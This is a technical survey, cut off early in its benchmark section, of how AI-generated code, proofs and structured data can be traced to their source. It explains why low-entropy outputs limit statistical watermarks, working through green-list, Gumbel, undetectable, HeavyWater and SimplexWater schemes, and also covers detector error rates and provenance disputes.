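# Tracing the origin of AI-written code, proofs and structured data

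## Predictable outputs and the questions asked about their origin

The provenance of a program, a proof or a data file is the record or evidence of where it came from and how it changed. Fahad, Fuad and Sakib (2026), in *PromptMark*, liken it to a chain of custody, which for software should lead from any file in use back to the commits (saved sets of changes) and the builders behind it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have made that chain harder to follow because their output can look just like a person's and often carries no label.

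*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science*, ran a classifier over more than 30 million commits on the code-hosting site GitHub and estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. The Complexity Science Hub's press release, *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, dates that figure to the end of 2024. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents by February 2026. Coding agents are programs that let a model edit files and run tests with little human input.

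One way to trace ordinary prose to a model is a statistical watermark, a bias in the model's choice of words that is set by a secret key and that a detector holding the key can test for. The watermark needs places where the model could just as well have written something else, and code, formal proofs (proofs in a language that a computer can check) and structured data have few of them. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), which proposed a widely used watermark, gives two examples of this difficulty, the sentence about the quick brown fox and a loop in C that adds up an array. After the first few words, a person and a machine would finish either one in much the same way, so the text alone doesn't show which of them wrote it, and a watermark that pushed the model towards a different ending would spoil the text.

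### How a model picks a token

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of one, and a typical vocabulary holds 50,000 or more. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

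The software running the model then either draws a token at random according to these probabilities or always takes the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. A low temperature $T$ concentrates the probability on the most probable token, and a high one spreads it across more tokens.

Entropy measures how much real choice there was at a step:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose only two tokens are plausible. If each has a probability of 50%, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. If one has 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, so a dozen such steps have about as much entropy as one coin toss. Temperature doesn't change the even split. Doubling it from 1 to 2 would turn the 99/1 split into about 91/9, with an entropy of 0.44 bits, and halving it to 0.5 would reduce the entropy to 0.0015 bits.

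Raising the temperature gives a watermark more choices to work with, but the extra choices are mostly mistakes. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) raised the temperature separately for the open and the predictable tokens in a model's mathematical reasoning. They found that raising it for the predictable tokens could reduce the output to nonsense.

They also measured how common predictable tokens are in over a million tokens of reasoning by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. Fragments of source code and pieces of mathematical expressions were among the most predictable. *WaterMod* (2025) likewise found lower average entropy for Python programs and school mathematics than for ordinary web text. The averages are very low for specialised code. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) had two models write seven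 routines in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming graphics chips, and measured a mean entropy per token of 0.058 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.101 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The paper does not give the base of its logarithm, but the first figure is about 0.06 or 0.08 bits on the two usual bases, so the average token in gpt-oss-120b's code was about as uncertain as the 99/1 choice, or less so.

### Free and forced tokens

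An average that low can still hide a few wide-open decisions among many forced ones. Suppose a prompt supplies the first line of this Python function and asks for the rest:

```python
def all_below(nums, limit):
    for x in nums:
        if x >= limit:
            return False
    return True
```

The opening of the body is a real choice, since the model could have written just `return all(x < limit for x in nums)`. The model could also have named the variable `n` or `item` instead of `x`, or written the comparison as `limit <= x`, which means the same as `x >= limit`. Nearly everything else follows from these choices. The words after `for x` are `in` and `nums`, and the grammar requires the colons and the indentation. Once the model has called the variable `x`, it has to use `x` again at the next mention.

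Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, use a very similar function to show how little a watermark can change before the program breaks. They add that human-written solutions in three standard sets of Python problems average only 57 tokens, so there are few open decisions in total, however open each one is. Code that describes digital circuits shows the same split. *EARL* (2025) found near-zero entropy on closing keywords such as `endmodule` and on number literals, and higher entropy on words like `if` that begin a new control structure.

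Formal proofs can be tighter still. Here is a one-line proof in Lean, a language with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step is valid:

```lean
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

Everything before `:=` states the theorem and normally comes from the prompt. The proof after it is a reference to a library result that the order of addition does not matter. The model has some choice at the start of the proof, since it could instead have written `by omega`, which calls an automatic procedure for arithmetic. Once it has written `Nat.add_`, the rest is almost completely determined.

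JSON is a text format for data records, made of field names and values:

```json
{"invoice": "A-1043", "total": 218.50, "note": "Buyer asked for a later delivery."}
```

If the prompt contains the invoice and lists the fields in order, the model only copies, except in `note`, where it can choose its wording. Without that field, it can vary only the spacing and whether it writes 218.5 or 218.50, a difference that disappears when a program reads the record. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) similarly divides machine-written settings for network switches into keywords, which belong to the vendor's fixed syntax, and parameters, which the user specifies. It treats high entropy on a parameter as a hint that the user's request left the value unclear.

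### Predictable to the model, unpredictable to a stranger

An output can be nearly certain for the model and still look random to everyone else. Imagine a prompt that contains a random 128-bit identifier and asks for a JSON record with the identifier in it. Nobody who sees only the record could have guessed those characters, yet the model had no choice about them. Information theory keeps the two things apart. If $X$ is the prompt and $Y$ the output, then

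$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid X) + I(X;Y)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the variety of outputs across all prompts, $H(Y \mid X)$ is the choice left to the model once it has the prompt, and $I(X;Y)$, the mutual information, is the part that comes from the prompt. A watermark in the model's choices can use only $H(Y \mid X)$. A company could generate millions of invoice records, no two alike, and still offer a watermark almost nothing to work with.

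Outputs can also vary less across prompts than one would expect. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* tested two models on writing graphics-chip programs for ten input sizes, at three temperatures, and let them choose certain performance settings. For matrix multiplication, three values accounted for up to 78% of the programs.

Token entropy measures the uncertainty about the next token after a particular beginning, while sequence entropy measures the uncertainty across all the complete answers a model might give. Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026), in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*, argue that this distinction matters for tasks such as translation, which have several good answers even though each is fairly predictable once begun. They expect less variety in code, which they group with factual question-answering.

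### Four questions about origin

Someone who asks where a file came from may want any of four answers:

- **Involvement:** did an AI system take any part in making it?
- **Model:** which provider's model was it?
- **Session:** which run of the model, with which prompts and which files in view?
- **Later history:** what happened to the output after the model produced it?

Teachers mostly ask whether AI was involved. *Editrail* (2026) collected accounts from programming instructors, who have few tools for checking this and rely largely on impressions, for example that code is too polished for the course or that several students have the same bug as ChatGPT. Builders of training sets also ask whether AI was involved, because they may want to exclude machine-written material. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) warn of a feedback loop in which generated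 code degrades the training data for future models. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) found that models wrote most of the explanations in datasets of software flaws, and they note that an explanation alone doesn't show who or what wrote it.

Even this simplest question can be hard to settle. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a contribution to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said they had used AI only to complete lines. The commits carried no agent's signature, and the public evidence does not show who was right. A yes would not have told the maintainer much anyway, since the answer would be yes whether AI had completed one line or written the whole program.

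AI tools label their output inconsistently. Khosravani and Mockus identified 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but searching for the agent's own account, the signal most adoption studies rely on, found only 3.3% of them.

Which model produced an output matters to a security reviewer who has found a flaw typical of one system, or to a regulator checking whether a provider marks its output. This is harder to determine than whether a model was involved at all, as *Code Fingerprints* (2026) points out, because the candidate models resemble each other. *AICD Bench* (2026) suggests identifying only the model's family, since the number of individual models keeps growing.

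Programmers ask about the session when they check their own work. One participant in *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) wanted a tool to show which sections of the code were generated and which prompts had produced them. Licence holders can have more at stake. In early 2026 there was a dispute over chardet, a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding. Its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, had rewritten it with Claude and moved it from the LGPL, which requires modified versions to keep the same terms, to the permissive MIT licence. LWN, a Linux news site, reported that the original author, Mark Pilgrim, called this a violation. Nobody disputed that Blanchard had used AI, or which model. In his defence, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Blanchard described the session. He said he had started in an empty repository without access to the old source and had told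 Claude not to base anything on LGPL code. The rewrite plan is still in the project's files.

A complete session log could confirm that account, but not whether the old code was in Claude's training data. Whether the new version must carry the LGPL is a separate, legal question. In a comment reposted by Willison (2026), Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the LGPL's third version, said he saw no basis so far for requiring it, because nobody had identified copyrightable material from earlier versions of the library in the new one. A participant on the legal mailing list of Fedora (2026), a Linux distribution that packages the library, expected more cases like it.

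Security reviewers need the later history, because a review of the model's output is out of date once someone edits that output. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of accepted Claude Code contributions were changed further. Regulators also have an interest. Fahad and colleagues mention US government purchasing policies under which software sellers are asked for proof of authorship and build integrity.

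Two related questions need different evidence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a method that searches a model's training data for the human code closest to an output, so that the people who wrote that code can be credited. This works only if the training data is open. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026) distinguishes who produced code from who owns it and who is accountable for it. For example, a programmer can be fully accountable for a file that a model wrote.

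### Error rates, hashes and signatures

Any detector that works from the text misses some AI-written (or watermarked) items and wrongly flags some human-written (or unmarked) ones. Its true positive rate is the share of AI items that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human items that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an item raises both rates. AUROC summarizes this trade-off as the chance that the detector gives a random AI item a higher score than a random human one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

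A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly in practice if AI items are rare. If agents wrote 59 of 1,000 commits, a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag about 47 agent commits and about 47 human ones, so about half of its flags would be wrong. Horikawa and colleagues found this problem in real data, where agents had made only 5.9% of the commits. After they removed the agents' signatures, their best detector reached an AUROC of 0.859, but at most 33.2% of the commits it flagged were by agents. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since some "human" commits in the data could be unsigned AI work.

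A single false positive can lead to a misconduct case against a student. *Argus* (2026), a system for sorting through programming homework, therefore never treats a high score as evidence of misconduct, since students who already knew how to program or who pasted in their code from another editor can also get high scores. For a similar reason, Lee and colleagues report true positive rates with the false positive rate held below 5%. A low overall false positive rate can still hide a much higher rate for some programming languages. In *From Tokens to Files* (2026), the rate for the worst language was ten times the overall rate, which puts people who write in less common languages at a disadvantage.

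Other methods rely on cryptography. A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from a file. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash completely, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. Even tidying a program's indentation breaks the match. A digital signature is a value made with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check who signed which bytes, but not whether the signer's statement is true.

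The methods fall into six families. Statistical watermarks bias the model's choice of tokens. The best-known design biases it towards a "green list" that a secret key selects at each step. Semantic watermarks put the mark in meaning or structure, for example in the choice between two equivalent constructions in a program. Retrieval-based detection compares a text with a provider's stored record of everything its model has produced. Style classifiers look for patterns typical of models in the finished text and don't require the provider's cooperation. Signed generation logs use attestations, which are signed statements about how a file was made, to connect a session to the file's hash. C2PA, an industry standard for metadata, gives a file a manifest, which is a signed bundle of statements about its origin and edits.

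## The theory of how much signal a predictable output can carry

Each token provides a little evidence of a statistical watermark, and a predictable token provides very little. A short calculation shows how little for the green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues.

### The green-list watermark

In its strictest form the watermark works as follows:

1. Before the model writes a token, the software computes a hash of the previous token.
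2. The hash seeds a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green half and a red half.
3. The model picks its next token from the green half only.

A detector with the same hash function and generator can rebuild every list from the text, without the model or the prompt, and count the green tokens. Someone who writes without knowing the lists picks a green token about half the time, so a long run of green tokens is very unlikely to occur by chance.

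The strict rule ruins predictable text. "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", and whenever "Obama" is red, the model has to write something else. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore prefer a softer rule, which adds a fixed boost $\delta$ to the score of every green token before the softmax. If the model gave token $k$ the probability $p_k$, its new probability is

$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k\, e^{\delta g_k}}{\sum_i p_i\, e^{\delta g_i}}$$

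where $g_i$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. With a boost of 2, the odds of a green token against a red one go up by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. That is enough to swing many close choices, but a token with nearly all the probability stays ahead even when it is red.

The detector then computes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds the chance level:

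$$z = \frac{|s|_G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $|s|_G$ is the number of green tokens among the $T$ tokens, and $\gamma$ is the green share of the vocabulary. A detection threshold of $z = 4$ falsely flags about 3 in 100,000 texts written independently of the green lists.

### How many tokens the green list needs

Suppose half the vocabulary is green, the boost is 2, the threshold is 4, and every token is an even choice between two candidates. A quarter of the time both candidates are green, and the result is green whatever the model does. A quarter of the time both are red. In the remaining half exactly one is green, and the boost raises its probability from 50% to $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88.1%. The chance of a green token is therefore

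$$g = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times 0.881 = 0.690$$

After $T$ tokens the expected z-score is

$$z = \frac{gT - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2} = 2\left(g - \tfrac12\right)\sqrt{T}$$

It reaches 4 when $T = 4/(g-\tfrac12)^2$, which is $4/0.1904^2$, or about 110 tokens.

Now suppose that every token has a favourite with a probability of 99%, and that the other 1% is thinly spread over the rest of the vocabulary, half of it green. When the favourite is green, the result is green 99.93% of the time, and when the favourite is red, 3.58% of the time:

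$$g = \tfrac12 \cdot \frac{0.995\,e^2}{0.995\,e^2 + 0.005} + \tfrac12 \cdot \frac{0.005\,e^2}{0.005\,e^2 + 0.995} = 0.5176$$

That is barely above one half, so the text needs $4/0.01756^2$, or about 13,000 tokens. If a single alternative token has the whole 1%, $g$ is 0.5170 and the text needs about 13,800 tokens. A 99/1 choice has about one-twelfth the entropy of an even one, but the text has to be about 125 times longer because the required length is inversely proportional to the square of the surplus of green tokens. For comparison, the Python solutions that Lee and colleagues counted average 57 tokens.

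At these lengths the expected score is 4, so only about half of the watermarked texts exceed the threshold. Detecting about 98% of them takes roughly 240 tokens in the even case and 29,000 in the 99% case.

The arithmetic treats every position as an independent trial with a fresh random list, but the previous token determines the list, so the same pair of tokens gets the same colour every time it appears. Code often repeats pairs such as `in range`, and a human-written file could exceed the threshold just because one of its common pairs happens to be green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated sequence only once. This leaves less text to count, although the discarded repeats are mostly predictable tokens that carried little signal.

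Real text mixes open and forced tokens. For this case the paper proves a lower bound on the green count, using a quantity called spike entropy:

$$S(p) = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{1 + c\,p_k}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\gamma)(e^\delta - 1)}{1 + \gamma(e^\delta - 1)}$$

Spike entropy falls as the probability piles up on a few tokens. If its average over the text is $\bar S$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|s|_G \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma e^\delta}{1 + \gamma(e^\delta-1)}\,\bar S\,T$$

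With the settings above, $c$ is about 0.76 and the bound is $0.88\,\bar S\,T$. A completely forced token has a spike entropy of 0.568, so it contributes $0.88 \times 0.568 = 0.50$ to the bound, which is exactly the chance level. The bound is quite loose. It guarantees a score of 4 only after about 210 even choices (110 by direct calculation) or about 115,000 choices at 99/1 (13,800 by direct calculation).

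Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested these settings on 200-token continuations of news articles by OPT-1.3B, a small open model. The average spike entropy was 0.807, which gives a theoretical lower bound of 142 green tokens on average. The actual average was 159.5, and 98.4% of the texts exceeded the detection threshold. Most of the undetected texts had low entropy, typically because they were passages the model had memorised from human writing. When the researchers excluded the quarter of texts with the lowest spike entropy, they detected all the rest. A longer text can still be detected despite a predictable stretch if the model had several plausible next tokens at enough other points, so a program with long comments is easier to mark than the same program without them.

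### Watermarks that leave the probabilities unchanged

The boost also makes mistakes more likely. In the 99/1 case, when the likelier token is red and the other is green, the green token's probability rises from 1% to 6.9%. Choosing the green token often introduces a bug in code, though in prose it may be a synonym.

A distortion-free watermark avoids this by changing only the source of the random numbers used to sample from the model. The software computes them from a secret key and the preceding text. The choices look just as random to a user, but a detector with the key can reproduce the numbers. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, designed a well-known scheme of this kind, the Gumbel method, while on leave at OpenAI. For each token $i$ in the vocabulary, the software computes a pseudorandom number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, then writes the token with the largest value of $u_i^{1/p_i}$,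 where $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$.

This rule picks each token with the same probability as before. The token with the largest $u_i^{1/p_i}$ is the one with the smallest $-\ln(u_i)/p_i$, which behaves like a random waiting time for an event with rate $p_i$. Event $i$ occurs first with probability $p_i$ divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates add up to 1, so this probability is $p_i$.

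The detector looks up each token's number and checks whether the numbers are unusually high, which doesn't require the probabilities. The numbers average 0.5 in unrelated text, while the number for a chosen token averages $1/(1+p_i)$. For an even choice between two tokens, that is 0.667. For a 99/1 choice, the average over both outcomes is 0.507. A forced token averages 0.5, the same as unrelated text, so it carries no signal.

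In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson confirms that the method needs a nonzero temperature and adds that a watermark can't be embedded when only one good output exists. OpenAI never deployed the method, but he says Google DeepMind has deployed something very similar in Gemini.

A user might notice the watermark even if the probabilities are unchanged, because the same key and preceding text always give the same numbers. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, understood Aaronson's guarantee to hold only while no two outputs share a stretch of a certain length, though programs often do. Their paper therefore sets a stricter standard: without the key, no feasible computation should distinguish the watermarked model from the original, however many prompts it tries.

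Their scheme works on the binary digits that encode the tokens. The software first lets the model write normally and tracks the *empirical entropy* of the output, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gave to the text it wrote. Once the total is high enough, the software feeds this opening block and the secret key into a pseudorandom function, which supplies a number $u_j$ for each later digit. It writes a 1 if $u_j$ is at most the model's probability of a 1, and a 0 otherwise. Since the opening block is unpredictable, two answers practically never use the same numbers.

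When output is predictable, the opening block can take up the whole text. If the block needs 128 bits of entropy, a common security level in cryptography, and the output averages 0.08 bits per token, the watermark starts only after 1,600 tokens.

To detect the mark, the software adds up $-\ln u_j$ for every 1 and $-\ln(1-u_j)$ for every 0. In unrelated text each term averages 1. In watermarked text, where $p$ is the model's probability of a 1, each term averages

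$$\int_0^p -\ln u\,du + \int_p^1 -\ln(1-u)\,du = 1 - p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The average exceeds 1 by exactly the entropy of the choice, measured in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). An even choice gives an average of 1.69, and a 99/1 choice gives 1.056. Each term varies randomly by about 1, so it takes roughly 5,300 99/1 choices for the excess to stand out as clearly as a green-list score of 4. The number is higher in a real model because each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 16 binary digits, and any digit that was already determined adds noise to the sum but no signal.

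*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) quotes the guarantee that comes with the scheme. Detection succeeds, except with negligible probability, on any stretch of length $\ell$ whose empirical entropy is at least

$$\frac{8}{\ln 2}\,\lambda\sqrt{\ell}$$

where $\lambda$ is the security parameter, which sets how small the chance of failure must be. The entropy of a text grows roughly in proportion to its length, while the requirement grows only with the square root, so any steady supply of entropy is enough in the end. Halving the supply makes the necessary length four times as long.

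This guarantee covers only unedited stretches. Undetectable watermarks that also survive edits have needed far more entropy. According to *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026), earlier designs typically require a fixed share of the tokens to each have entropy on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that logarithm is about 16 bits, the entropy of a nearly even choice among all of them. The paper's own scheme needs only one bit per token in a fixed share of the tokens.

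The scheme randomly assigns a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary. The watermark is a string of bits that looks random but contains enough redundancy to survive errors. At each step the software draws two candidate tokens from the model. If one stands for 0 and the other for 1, it writes the one that matches the next bit of the string. Otherwise it picks either of them. When the model is choosing between two equally likely tokens, the written token matches the string 62.5% of the time. When one token has a 99% probability and the other 1%, it matches 50.5% of the time. The watermark provably survives random substitutions in almost half of the tokens, but the guarantee applies only to "sufficiently long" text, and a function with five or six open decisions is too short.

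*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) also proves a general limit on robustness. No watermark can withstand every quality-preserving change if the person making the changes can judge the quality of an output and has a source of small random changes. Those changes must preserve quality often enough and together be able to reach the whole range of good outputs.

### A limit for every distortion-free watermark

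The schemes so far differ a lot in how much signal they get from the same text. *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the most that any scheme could get, whatever its design.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model responds to a given prompt with the complete output $x$. Each secret key determines a set of outputs that the detector would flag. A distortion-free watermark with a false positive rate of at most $\alpha$ has to meet two conditions:

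- Averaged over all keys, the model still writes each $x$ with probability $p(x)$.
- For any fixed string, the share of keys that flag it is at most $\alpha$.

The second condition has to hold for every string, because a person could have written any of them. With code, people often write the same string that the model is most likely to write.

The true positive rate is the probability that the model writes some $x$ *and* the key flags that same $x$, added up over all $x$. For each $x$, this probability can't exceed $p(x)$, since the model doesn't write $x$ more often than that. It can't exceed $\alpha$ either, since the key doesn't flag $x$ more often than that. Therefore

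$$\text{true positive rate} \;\le\; \sum_x \min\bigl(p(x), \alpha\bigr)$$

If the model always gives the same output, the limit on the detection rate is the false positive rate, $\alpha$, so the detector flags the model's text no more often than a person's. With eight equally likely outputs and a false positive rate of 1%, the limit is $8 \times 1\%$, or 8%. With $M$ equally likely outputs, it is $M\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1. Near-certain detection at a false positive rate of one in a million therefore requires a million equally likely outputs, or about 20 bits of entropy.

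An average of 20 bits of entropy is not enough if it is unevenly distributed across outputs. A model that gives one standard answer 99% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among $2^{2000}$ unusual ones has about 20 bits of entropy. But a distortion-free watermark can detect barely more than 1% of its outputs, because the standard answer contributes at most one in a million to the sum. Christ and colleagues therefore use the empirical entropy of the particular output, which is 0.014 bits for the standard answer.

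A watermark can reach the limit, at least in principle. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs with Fixed and Optimizable Common Randomness*, illustrate this with a model that has three possible outputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and an allowed false positive rate of 1/4. The key supplies a random number between 0 and 1:

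| Random number | Model writes | Detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | $a$ | $a$ |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | $b$ | $b$ |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | $c$ | $c$ |
| 2/3 to 1 | $a$ or $b$, to make up their totals | nothing |

The detector flags no string more than a quarter of the time, and it catches $1/4 + 1/4 + 1/6$, or two thirds, of the model's outputs. The third it misses consists entirely of $a$ and $b$, the outputs more probable than $\alpha$.

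The detector in this example has to know the model's probabilities, and for a language model that means having the prompt. Huang and colleagues calculate that a detector without this knowledge misses about 37 percentage points more in the worst case, but that the loss becomes negligible for long texts with enough entropy. In work by He and colleagues, a fixed detector can reach the same limit without knowing the model if the designer may also choose how the shared random numbers are distributed. They describe their constructions as proofs of what is possible for whole outputs, which would still need to be adapted to writing one token at a time.

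Existing schemes fall far short of the limit. At the green list's false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000, 14 even choices give 16,384 equally likely outputs and a detection limit of 52%, whereas the green list needs 110 tokens to catch half of the texts. With 99/1 choices, the limit reaches 50% at about 170 tokens, because half of the outputs then contain the less likely token at least twice and are each rare enough to count in full. The green list needs 13,800 tokens. More generally, Huang and colleagues show that if $h$ is the entropy per token, the necessary length grows like $\frac{1}{h}\log\frac{1}{h}$ for the best possible watermark and like $1/h^2$ for earlier ones. Halving the entropy slightly more than doubles the first length and quadruples the second.

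They compared their scheme with published results for earlier ones on MarkMyWords, a watermarking benchmark, with Llama 2 7B as the model. The table shows the average number of tokens needed for detection at a false positive rate below 2%:

| Watermark | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 65 | 63 | 77 | 136 |
| Aaronson's Gumbel method | impossible | 890 | 190 | 93 |
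| Christ and colleagues | impossible | over half missed | over half missed | 386 |
| Huang and colleagues | impossible | 60.5 | 24 | 15 |

At temperature 0 the model's output is fixed, and of the four only the green list works, because it alone changes what the model writes. The low figures in the last row come from a detector with access to the model. The comparison doesn't measure robustness to edits.

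### HeavyWater and SimplexWater

In practice, a detector rarely has the prompt, so Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, looked for the best watermark that can be detected without it. They concentrated on positions in the text where the most likely next token has a probability of at least one half. In their measurements on Llama and Mistral models, such positions made up over 90% of the total in routine tasks.

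A watermark can be described in terms of *side information*, the random value that the generating software and the detector both compute for each token, usually from a key and the preceding text. For the green list, the side information is the colouring of the vocabulary. A score function assigns a number to every combination of token and side information, and the detector averages these numbers over the text. The designer wants watermarked text to score as far above the chance level as possible, whatever the model's probabilities are.

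To pick a token, the software in effect fills in a table with one row per token and one column per value of the side information. Each row must add up to that token's probability, and all columns must have the same total. Within these limits, the software puts as much probability as it can into the cells with high scores. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem because it has the same form as shipping goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest cost. The watermark is distortion-free because the row totals are the model's own probabilities.

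SimplexWater gives each token a score of 0 or 1 in every column, so a token's scores form a string of zeros and ones. With four tokens and three columns, the strings could be 000, 101, 011 and 110. If two tokens each have a probability of one half, the watermark can gain only in columns where their strings differ, and the surplus over chance is half the share of such columns. The designer doesn't know in advance which tokens will be the likely ones, so every pair of strings should differ in as many columns as possible.

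Engineers have long worked on the same problem for error-correcting codes, whose messages must differ enough that noise can't turn one into another. The Plotkin bound, a result from 1960, implies that among $m$ strings some pair differs in at most $\frac{m}{2(m-1)}$ of the places. This limit is two thirds for four strings and barely more than half for a real vocabulary. Simplex codes reach the bound, and the four strings above are a small example. Tsur and colleagues call SimplexWater optimal among watermarks with 0/1 scores on this basis.

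For an even choice with a large vocabulary, SimplexWater's surplus is 0.25, compared with 0.19 for the green list with a boost of 2, which cuts the required length from 110 tokens to 64. The gain comes mainly from how SimplexWater picks tokens. When exactly one of two equally likely candidates has a score of 1, SimplexWater always picks it, while the green list with the boost does so only 88% of the time. The code itself adds little, because the strings of randomly drawn green lists also differ in about half their places on average.

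A 99/1 choice is much harder to watermark. The watermark can't make the rival appear more than 1% of the time, so it should choose the rival where its score exceeds the favourite's by the most. With scores of 0 and 1, that difference is at most 1, so the surplus is at most 0.01 and the text needs at least 40,000 tokens. The green list needs only 13,800 because it makes the rival appear more than 1% of the time.

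| Tokens needed to catch about half of the texts | Every token 50/50 | Every token 99/1 |
|---|---|---|
| Green list with a boost of 2 | 110 | 13,800 |
| 0/1 scores, probabilities unchanged | 64 | 40,000 |
| General limit, detector knows model and prompt | 14 | 170 |

HeavyWater gets more out of the rare appearances by using scores that vary widely. The designer draws every score at random, before any text exists, from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. With enough columns the rival's 1% can then go to places where its score is far above the favourite's. If $\lambda$ now stands for the highest probability a favourite can have and $Q$ for the quantile function of the difference between two scores, the surplus in the least favourable case approaches

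$$\int_{1-\lambda}^{1} Q(u)\,du$$

Since the difference between two such scores is equally likely to be positive or negative, this integral equals the contribution of the largest differences, those in the top $1-\lambda$ of the distribution. A heavier tail makes these differences larger. Aaronson's Gumbel method is a special case with an unlimited number of columns and scores from the Gumbel distribution, which isn't heavy-tailed. HeavyWater uses 1,024 columns and draws its scores from a lognormal distribution, which worked best in the experiments.

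Tsur and colleagues tested both watermarks on coding tasks and finance questions, using Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They measured detection by the p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high, and distortion by how improbable the watermarked text was under the original model. HeavyWater gave the strongest detection of the distortion-free schemes they compared, which included the Gumbel method and a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID. For Llama 2 on the finance questions, the two new watermarks needed the fewest tokens to reach a p-value of 0.001.

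Switching from the green list (with a boost of 2) to one of the new watermarks improved the p-value on code by up to 250% on a logarithmic scale, which would turn a p-value of 1 in 100 into 1 in 10 million. The gain is relative, so a file with almost no signal would still have very little after a 250% increase. The theory behind both watermarks assumes fresh, perfectly random side information for every token, but a hash of the preceding tokens only approximates this.

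### What distortion buys

Both watermarks have an optional setting that raises the probability of high-scoring tokens beyond what the model intended, and Tsur and colleagues report that a small amount of this improves detection considerably. The general limit shows how much it can help. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of probability that the watermark moves from some outputs to others. According to Huang and colleagues and He and colleagues, as long as there are enough rare outputs to move it to, the limit becomes

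$$\text{true positive rate} \;\le\; \sum_x \min\bigl(p(x), \alpha\bigr) + \varepsilon$$

with a maximum of 1. Each percentage point of probability that the watermark moves therefore buys at most one percentage point of detection. If the model would always have given the same output, the limit is $\alpha + \varepsilon$, and catching half of its outputs requires it to write something else about half the time.

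Whether a watermark does any harm depends on what it changes the output to. In the Python function `all_below`, it could harmlessly turn `x >= limit` into `limit <= x`. A change that introduced a bug would count towards $\varepsilon$ in the same way. Zhang and colleagues point out that no watermark is possible when a mathematics problem has a single solution and a prescribed way of writing it. Some one-line proofs come close to this.

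Watermarking a short program can make it much less likely to be correct while adding little signal for detection. Suppose the program has 57 tokens, each with one right candidate at 99% and one wrong candidate at 1%. Without a watermark, the model gets all 57 right 56% of the time. A green list with a boost of 2 raises the average chance of the wrong candidate from 1% to 2.3%, which reduces the share of correct programs to 27%. The expected z-score rises only from 0 to 0.26, far below the threshold of 4.

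In real programs, most forced tokens are far more certain than 99%, but at a few points the model has several plausible choices. Watermarks such as SWEET try to leave the forced tokens alone by boosting green tokens only where the entropy exceeds a threshold. Even where the model has a choice, its probabilities don't show which alternatives would still compile and pass the tests, so the theory doesn't give the number of working programs that a given amount of signal would break.

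## Benchmark tests of token-level watermarks on code

Researchers usually test code watermarks on small programming problems with known answers. The most common collections are HumanEval, with 164 Python problems, and MBPP, from which Lee and colleagues took 500. Each problem has a description, a set of tests and a solution by a human programmer. The experiment has three steps:

1. A code model writes programs for each problem while the watermark biases its choice of tokens.
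2. The researchers run the tests and compute pass@1, the share of problems that the model solves at the first attempt.
3. The detector scores the watermarked programs and the human solutions. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags, say, 5% of the human solutions, and then count how many watermarked programs it flags.

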